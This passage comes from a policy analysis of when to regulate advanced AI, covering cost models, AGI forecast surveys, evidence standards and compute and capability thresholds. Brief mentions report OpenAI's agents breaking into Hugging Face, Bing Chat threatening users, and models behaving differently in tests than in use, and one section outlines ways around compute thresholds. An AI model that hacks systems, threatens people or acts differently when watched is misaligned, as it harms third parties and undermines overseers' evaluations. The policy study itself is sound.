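Let c = 1, p = 0.1, r = 0.5 and H = 50. If warnings are reliable (s = 0.8), the left side is 0.1 × 0.2 × 24 = 0.48 and the right side is 0.9, so waiting is better. If they are unreliable (s = 0.2), the left side rises to 1.92, so acting now is better. The two options are equally good at s = 0.625.

The case for only monitoring thus depends heavily on how reliable the warning is, and a warning helps only if legislators act on it in time. If testers would spot the danger nine times in ten, but legislators would then act in time only six times in ten, s is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. With these numbers, that is too low to justify waiting.

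The choice also depends on the cost of early rules and the size of the harm. If early rules cost 3 instead of 1, waiting is better however poor the warnings are. If the harm is 500 instead of 50, waiting is better only when s is above about 0.96. People who expect a catastrophe will therefore find almost any warning system inadequate, while people who expect moderate harm can reasonably rely on one.

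The assumption that early and late rules work equally well is doubtful. Ball would say that late rules work better because the people writing them will know more. If early rules prevented only a fifth of the harm and late ones still prevented half, waiting would be better even at s = 0.2. But officials may write rules badly in an emergency, and by then companies may be powerful enough to weaken them.

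The example also leaves out false alarms, which would make waiting less attractive, and foreign rivals, which could make early rules less effective. It treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equivalent to a certain loss of the same expected size, although many people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid a risk of extinction. The government in the example chooses only once, but in practice it can start with light rules and tighten or repeal them later.

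A deeper objection is that nobody knows p. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate predictions against. But a government doesn't need an exact figure. With the original numbers, acting now is better when p is above about 5 per cent if s is 0.2, and above about 17 per cent if s is 0.8. Officials only have to judge whether p is above or below the threshold. If they can't, they need a policy that works reasonably well in both cases.

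### Formal models of timing

Economists have built fuller models in which society learns about a danger over time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors that can switch from an old technology to a new one, which improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster strikes, some sectors that have already switched can't switch back, and the damage they do is proportional to the technology's power. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20 per cent and falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one.

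In that example, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − gₙ)].

N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the value of everything a trapped sector would lose. In it, δ is the damage as a multiple of output, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and gₒ and gₙ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

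Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt the new technology slowly at first and speed up later. More surprisingly, they find that if potential damage is large, a faster-growing technology generally calls for slower adoption. The last term explains why. With ρ at 4 per cent and gₙ at 2.6 per cent, dividing by their difference multiplies a year's net damage by about 71. With gₙ at 3.8 per cent, the multiple is 500. Full adoption takes about 40 years in the first case and almost 60 in the second. The 60-year figure depends heavily on a growth rate that almost equals the discount rate, so it is a poor guide to any actual timetable. If potential damage is small, faster growth favours faster adoption.

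Waiting in this model means delaying the technology, whereas in political debate it usually means delaying the rules. Acemoglu and Lensman find that unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy they examine is a form of direct regulation that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer safety record.

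They caution that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. The most important assumption for AI is that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how much they use the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, limiting its use also slows learning about the danger.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. An "adaptive speed limit" gives the best outcome in the worst case. It caps how far the company may scale in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. A company that stays below the cap usually does so because it has learned something worrying or expects to learn more,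 and society benefits from its caution. Among the policies that do equally well in the worst case, the adaptive speed limit is the only one that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

A speed limit that changes with the evidence needs monitoring, but monitoring alone would leave the company free to go too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't specify where to set the limit or how to enforce it. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them. They wrote this before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a good outcome doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking.

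For a delay to help, safety research also has to make progress during it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI by no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't catch up. Without protection, the final model in his scenario is about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's computing power, the research takes about 17.2 months. Development can last at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. Safety research must therefore be at least 57 per cent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, or no policy can keep both promises.

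If research is somewhat more productive than that minimum, a company can do safety research first and then follow its original schedule a year late. In Gan's scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. The numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Public funding for that research could therefore help a regulator learn how much protection a delay would provide.

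Simpler simulations deserve less weight. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) bases its simulation on the dates of the EU AI Act, which came into force 20 months after ChatGPT's launch. Passing the law a year earlier cuts the simulated social burden by 64 per cent, while halving the two-year rollout cuts it by 30 per cent. Most of that difference arises because the first change brings the midpoint of the rollout forward by a year and the second by only six months.

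### How much evidence to demand

The debate over "evidence-based AI policy" involves the same disagreement about timing. When California was considering SB 1047, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he said regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

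Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors stated this view more carefully in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They wanted "a high evidentiary standard" for risks that would justify "highly committal policy". They proposed four milestones: a list of ways AI could cause harm, research on how much AI adds to existing risks, a list of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to different conditions.

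*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is indispensable but argues that setting too high a standard of evidence for regulation can stop governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and others give no sign until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, which encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings.

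Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research as a way to delay regulation. They criticise Bommasani and his co-authors on this ground, because five of the 17 had ties to AI or technology companies that were not disclosed in their article. A note was later added to the article acknowledging that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name them.

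Undisclosed interests are a good reason to read an argument closely, but they don't make it wrong. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because by the mid-1960s there was strong evidence that smoking killed people, whereas the evidence for an AI catastrophe is still mostly indirect. The history shows that companies can misuse a demand for evidence, so a government that demands evidence should say what would be enough and who has to produce it. Casper and colleagues find the four milestones too vague for this, since a public database of AI risks already seemed to meet the first.

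The two sides mainly disagree about rules that restrict development before the evidence is strong. They are closer on rules that produce evidence. Bommasani and his co-authors supported incident reporting, testing and monitoring, but didn't say what role regulators should play. Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals for finding and studying risks, and they find room for improvement in all seven jurisdictions they examine, including the United States, the EU and China. In a later article, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and 19 co-authors examine how policy can speed up the production of evidence.

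The International AI Safety Report calls the same problem the "evidence dilemma" and doesn't take a side. Its 2025 edition mentioned two ways to ease it. Governments and companies can set measures that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, or require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. The first approach needs a reliable trigger. The second puts the burden of proof on the developer, which usually knows the most about the model, but it also blocks harmless models that developers can't prove are safe.

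### Three policies for an uncertain future

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They therefore want governments to make society more resilient to harm, for example by improving computer security, and to collect better evidence about how AI is used and how it fails. They oppose trying to limit powerful AI to a few organisations because they think the limits would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power.

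If resilience cut the harm, H, from 50 to 10 in the worked example, the burden of early rules would outweigh their benefit, however poor the warnings were. Much resilience work is useful even if AI progress stalls. But nobody can recover from extinction, and slow adoption doesn't protect people from a single company's system, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Winter and Bullock's plan to build government capacity mostly raises s. They would give CAISI a basis in law and a larger budget, and create a reserve of outside experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. They think reporting duties would take companies little work, because a rule proposed during the Biden administration would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months. They think governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, even if there is a 95 per cent chance that the money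 for a given measure is wasted.

The worked example gives a smaller figure. If preparation raised s from 0.2 to 0.8, the expected cost of waiting would fall from 4.52 to 3.08, compared with 3.5 for acting now. Preparing and waiting would then be the best policy if preparation cost less than 0.42, about two-fifths of the cost of the rules.

But knowing about a danger doesn't give officials the power to stop it. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government appeared to use such powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Without new powers, though, officials who saw a danger might have to wait for Congress. A better option, which Winter and Bullock also mention, is a law that takes effect only when a stated condition is met.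 Legislators could debate it calmly in advance, but they would have to define a trigger that officials could measure in time.

Barnett goes further and wants governments to preserve their ability to halt AI, though he doesn't ask them to halt it now. They would track AI chips, limit the spread of chipmaking equipment and negotiate with China. New chips would work only if they reported their location, and small buyers would mostly rent computing power instead of owning chips. Developers would have to report capabilities and incidents, as Winter and Bullock also recommend.

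Barnett describes the present downsides of these measures as relatively small. That is plausible for reporting, but less so for restricting who may own AI chips, because his plan would leave most computing power with a few large companies. Ball fears that concentration, and Narayanan and Kapoor object to it too. Governments can require reports and protect whistleblowers without taking a side in this dispute, but they can't decide who may own chips without taking one. Barnett argues that chips become harder to track as more of them spread.

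## What surveys and forecasts say about AGI and its regulation

In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that AGI was at least decades away and cited a survey of AI researchers. According to the passage that MIRI quotes, 80 per cent of them thought human-level AI would arrive eventually, and half thought it at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. The survey only weakly supported the claim that AGI was "very unlikely" within 20 years, because someone who sees even odds by 2040 will usually see a fair chance by 2036. Researchers have since come to expect AGI sooner, and forecasters now disagree about whether it is a year or several decades away.

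### Current forecasts

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) presents the results of the fourth round, from December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, together with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May of that year, from at least 264 experts and superforecasters.

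Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online survey of 103 researchers that Cybernews, a technology news site, conducted in October 2026. The AI Futures Project builds models of AI progress and wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Who answered | What they forecast | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
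| 2,778 researchers (AI Impacts, 2023) | AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help | 2047 |
| 1,580 researchers (AI Impacts, December 2024) | The same | 2042 |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026) | AI on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
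| Superforecasters (same survey) | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users (July 2026) | A system that passes a set of tests, including a long conversation with judges and the assembly of a model car | 2032 |
| 103 researchers (Cybernews, October 2026) | AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 2029 to 2031 |
| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | AI that could replace all of an AI company's human researchers | 2027 |

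The Cybernews date comes from adding up the researchers' answers. About 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent expected it in three to five years, for a total of about 65 per cent. More than half also thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect that breakthrough soon.

The newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), also predicts the earliest arrival of AGI. It draws on work by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They concluded that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably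 arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development, and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Three of the methods used by Lifland and colleagues give similar dates. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. But all three methods rely on data from inside AI companies, so an error in that data could affect all of them. METR's own estimate of the overall acceleration ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees that progress is accelerating, but puts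 the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that others are overreacting.

### Why the dates differ

Some of these groups are forecasting different things. For example, an AI that can replace AI researchers doesn't need to be able to run a law firm. Metaculus users expected a "weakly general" system, which doesn't have to assemble anything, in 2028, and a system that must be able to do so in 2032. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted in October 2026 that AGI would arrive in 2027 but did not define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this makes it hard to say in a year's time whether the prediction came true.

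Definitions don't explain all of the spread. The Forecasting Research Institute asks only about non-physical work and lets the AI fail at a tenth of the tasks. AI Impacts sets a harder test by asking about every task, yet its respondents expect AI to pass it eight years sooner. One reason may be that AI Impacts asks when such AI will be feasible, while the Institute asks when most of its panel will agree that a product on the market qualifies.

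The wording of a question can matter even more. AI Impacts asked some researchers when AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two dates should be close, because a machine that can do every task can do every job, but in the latest round they were 2042 and 2098. The survey team could not fully explain the gap, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). People can therefore cite the same survey to argue that experts think AGI is near or that they think it is remote.

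Analysts also influence the results. Each respondent to AI Impacts' surveys gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10 per cent chance by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2045. An analyst then fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and combines the curves. Both steps require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

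Most forecasts also come with conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the probability of AGI reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The panel's conditional probabilities were 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, which puts the 50 per cent point overall at around 2057. The AI Futures Project's date assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a government can't use it to predict what would happen under strict rules, which would change the date.

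Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses and got a response rate of 10 per cent. People at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI. Company researchers may be better informed because they see unpublished systems, but they also have careers and often money invested in fast progress.

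Self-selection can greatly change estimates of AI risk. In 2023, researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a median probability of 5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a talk at Harvard gave a median answer of between 40 and 60 per cent to a similar question before the talk began. The slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years may explain part of the difference, but people who attend an event on AI risk are also likely to be worried already.

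Some of the disagreement may be due to timing, and nobody knows how the same people would answer now. The AI Impacts answers were 21 months old when they were published. The Forecasting Research Institute closed its survey two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and about half a year before the METR estimate.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Public figures have often predicted that AI would advance faster than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had reached their deadlines by September 2026. The prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The other four failed: that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, that it would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end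 of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site has no named author and picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most. Benaich's yearly predictions give a less selective record. According to Lee, Benaich judged two of his previous ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

Surveys of researchers seem to have erred in the other direction. In 2016 the AI Impacts respondents gave even odds of AGI by 2061, 45 years away. By the end of 2024, eight years later, the expected wait had fallen by 27 years, to 18. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. This suggests that the researchers had underestimated how fast AI would improve, though it doesn't prove that the new date is right.

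Forecasts of specific test results are easier to check. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast METR's time horizon. This measures the length of software task, by the time it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80 per cent success, the best model's time horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that experts expected over eight months had happened within three weeks.

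Three of the four failed predictions in the ledger were about AI replacing or joining human workers, whereas survey respondents and panellists mostly underestimated what AI could do in tests. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations adopt AI much more slowly than its capabilities improve. So a government worried about unemployment may have more time to act than the boldest forecasts imply, but one worried about dangerous capabilities inside an AI company can't count on the same delay.

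The AI Futures Project has been wrong in both directions. Its April 2025 scenario had AI automating its own development in 2027. At the end of that year the group moved its forecast about three years later and put superintelligence in 2034, as The Independent reported in *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the same three researchers were "somewhat more confident" because they had better evidence (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Yet even under their fastest forecast, the pace of progress they estimated three months later had less than a 4 per cent chance of occurring.

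Such large swings are a reason to doubt any single date, including 2027, although it is sensible to change a forecast when evidence arrives, and few groups publish their mistakes so openly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI itself, so nobody can check how reliable their probabilities are.

### What a distant median can hide

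People who say AGI is decades away usually mean the year by which it has even odds of arriving. A policy also has to deal with the years before then. The table below shows the probabilities given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The last column multiplies them by the 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives before 2100.

| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
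| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |

The overall figures are rough, because they combine the median answers to two questions, and no single expert necessarily holds both views. But even this relatively slow forecast implies about a one-in-five chance of AGI within 13 years. If a testing agency needs six years to become effective, a government would have to start by 2033 to have it ready by 2039. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

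These are probabilities of AGI, not of a disaster. If AGI had a one-in-four chance of being dangerous, a 20 per cent chance of AGI would mean a 5 per cent chance of dangerous AGI. In the earlier worked example, that was about enough to justify early rules, but only if warnings were unreliable. The Institute's forecast is therefore a good reason to prepare soon, but a much weaker reason to introduce licensing immediately. If the AI Futures Project is right, a six-year preparation plan would finish years too late, and governments would have to rely on powers they already have or can create within months.

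Serious harm could also come before AGI. A study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. Over three anonymous rounds in late 2025, the experts saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that they judged 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Assuming cost-effective precautions, they put only five above that level. The researchers counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so the result is weak evidence about human extinction. But it suggests many experts see large risks this decade, whatever they think about AGI.

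### What experts and the public want

In 2023, experts broadly agreed on safety practices, though not on when AGI would arrive. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, published that year, Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. About 98 per cent agreed that companies trying to build AGI should assess risks before releasing a model, test for dangerous capabilities and allow outside audits. The survey covered what companies should do, however, and someone can favour audits without wanting a law that requires them.

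Researchers are much more divided about slowing AI down. In the latest AI Impacts survey, Portfolio reports, 34 per cent were most optimistic about faster progress over the next five years, 34 per cent about slower progress and 29 per cent about the current speed. Yet their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or a similar loss of human power had doubled since 2023, to 10 per cent. Many researchers who take the danger seriously evidently don't favour slowing down. Funding had broader support, with 72 per cent in favour of more research on AI safety.

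Later surveys show more support for slowing down, but they had different respondents. Nearly 40 per cent of the researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping that development. The higher figure may come from the same survey and combine the researchers who wanted to slow development with those who wanted to stop it.

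Some people who expect AGI soon still argue for restraint in regulating it. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI was five to ten years away. By October 2026 he thought it was two or three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He still said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", as Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports. He leads a company that such regulation would cover, but Dean Ball, who also expects powerful AI soon, makes a similar argument.

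The public is more wary of AI than experts are. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast". The public's wariness doesn't seem to come from expecting AGI sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, members of the public thought AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks in 2037, while experts said 2030. Yet only 42 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts. Evidence that AGI is remote might therefore do little to reduce public support for regulation.

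People who say AI is moving "too fast" might want a ban on superintelligence, compulsory testing, or only more caution from companies. Survey answers also depend on whether the question mentions a specific risk. When AI Impacts asked researchers directly, 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power. When a different survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3 per cent named existential risk as the main one. Researchers can think a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about other problems from day to day, so neither figure shows how many would support a law to prevent one.

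## Whether capability thresholds can be measured in time

Forecasters disagree too much for a government to plan around any one date, so the case for waiting depends on measuring what AI systems can do. Officials need a warning sign they can recognise early enough to act. In the moderate-harm case of the earlier worked example, waiting was the better policy only if the chance of a timely warning was above 62.5 per cent.

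### The milestones of 2016

President Obama said in 2016 that there was "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence approaching. That year, the National Science and Technology Council asked researchers how government could recognise such progress. They gave three kinds of answer, which MIRI reproduces.

Some looked for broader and less structured abilities, such as a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. AI has made a lot of progress on broad tasks done on a computer, but much less on physical ones. In a January note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

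Others looked for a single method that could do work that previously needed several. Large language models have largely met this milestone. In 2016 engineers mostly built separate systems for translating, answering questions and writing code, and now one model does all three.

The remaining answers named specific technical problems, especially transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to many others. Developers have mostly met this milestone too, since they now routinely train a model once on a huge amount of text and then adapt it to many uses. A strict judge could object that people also keep learning from experience, whereas GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

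Two of the three signs have therefore largely appeared, and people still disagree about whether AGI is near. The researchers did not say how long after a milestone AGI would follow, and the Council did not say what government should do when AI reached one. No US agency seems to have announced that AI had met a milestone, or to have changed policy because of it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) traces a wave of AI policy, including President Biden's 2023 order and three international summits, to the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. GPT-3, which used much the same method, had come out two years earlier without any comparable response, so governments were reacting to ChatGPT's popularity rather than to a scientific milestone.

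### The fire alarm debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, predicted this kind of confusion in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. When students were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent did so when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that people who see smoke are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps mainly because everyone knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He thought no event before AGI itself would serve as such an alarm for AI.

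One of his reasons was that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he produced one three years later. These examples were chosen because they are surprising, so they can't show how often insiders misjudge the timing, but they do show that experts' confidence is weak evidence that they are right.

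Yudkowsky also argued that any impressive result can be interpreted in two ways. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. This argument has held up well. Some researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AGI already existed, though most did not, and such disagreement may continue even after AGI arrives.

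Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts replied that people rarely get such an alarm for any danger, including fire. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a real fire alarm rang too, and people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. Grace thinks groups usually respond to danger through conversation. Someone mentions a smell, someone else goes to look, and concern rises or falls with what they find. In her example of the ozone layer, a few scientists worried first, then a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences supported them, and several countries banned the chemicals responsible. She thinks embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it.

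Events since then support parts of both arguments. Researchers have become more worried that AI will cause human extinction, and legislators have written bills to prevent it. No single alarm caused this, which fits Grace's account. But concern may still be building too slowly, since researchers remain evenly split on whether faster or slower progress would be better, and the US president calls the danger a hoax.

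Grace's most useful point for governments is that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everybody must then do. A person who has already promised to leave when the alarm rings can go without seeming frightened. Legislators could similarly agree on a response and a threshold before anyone knows which model will reach it, though they would still need something to measure.

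### Why compute is an early but unreliable signal

The amount of computation used in training is the easiest thing to measure. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token follows from how training works. For each token, the computer multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 10¹² parameters trained on 2 × 10¹³ tokens therefore needs about

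6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

This is just above 10²⁶, the level at which Biden's order required developers to report to the government. Training on 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens instead would take 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the developer would not have to report, although the two models would probably be almost equally capable.

A compute threshold can alert officials before a model exists. Big training runs are also hard to hide because companies need large numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Scholefield and colleagues describe compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for finding models that deserve a closer look.

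But compute has a basic weakness as an alarm, because nobody knows how much of it makes a model dangerous. The proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues review set their lowest thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousand-fold range.

Better training methods also make any fixed threshold outdated. One treaty proposal would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, while other researchers suggest reviews as often as every couple of months. A yearly review might be adequate at the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, but at the fastest rate the threshold would be 60 times too high by the next review.

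Developers can also improve a model's performance without further training, by letting it work longer on each problem. This takes more computation at inference, when someone runs the finished model, and a threshold based only on training computation doesn't count it. Researchers disagree about whether thresholds should include inference too. Barnett points out that if dangerous performance requires a lot of computation at inference, people may be able to achieve it only in large data centres that officials already monitor.

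Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, creates another gap because the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities. Training a model with 5 × 10¹⁰ parameters on 5 × 10¹² tokens of text takes about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, an eightieth of the total in the example. The small model will usually be weaker than the one it learned from, but it may still be good at the skill that worries officials.

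Barnett adds that developers may learn to spread one training run across many groups of chips, each too small to attract an inspection. The whole run would still be above the threshold, but officials might never find out.

### How to build a capability threshold

A capability threshold targets the danger itself, but it takes more work to design. Designing one for hacking would require five steps.

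1. They write a threat model, which is an account of who could cause what harm and how. For example, criminals with little technical skill might use a model to break into hospital networks.
2. They design an evaluation that resembles the threat, such as a set of copies of real hospital networks for the model to attack.
3. They choose a trigger level, for example success against three networks out of ten without human help.
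4. They leave a safety margin between the trigger and the level at which serious harm becomes likely, because tests can miss abilities and models keep improving while people decide what to do.
5. They specify a response, such as stronger security, limits on who can use the model, or a halt to its release.

A threshold without a response only provides information, and one without a safety margin provides it too late.

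OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, contains thresholds of this kind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places a model at the "Critical" level for hacking if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model at that level requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. Executive Order 14409 also uses a threshold for hacking, but its benchmark is classified.

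Evaluation is the hardest part to get right. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a prompt's wording can greatly alter a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every way AI might cause harm. UK AISI itself has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Models can also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

A high score is also difficult to interpret. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that can answer exam questions about viruses may be unable to help a beginner make one. He suggests that researchers first decide what result would convince policymakers and the public, then design a test that could produce it. One such test would be a randomised trial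 of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. But developers may have replaced the model before a careful trial is finished. A quick exam gives an earlier answer, but sceptics can easily dismiss it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a forum the Federation held at the US Capitol in September 2025 for about 80 people from government, industry and research. Participants thought existing benchmarks were poorly suited to judging risks to national security. The Federation suggested watching for abilities such as automating research and development, working independently for long periods, or contributing meaningfully to military decisions. These abilities are closer to what governments care about, but testers would still have to decide what counts as a meaningful contribution.

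### What testers have found

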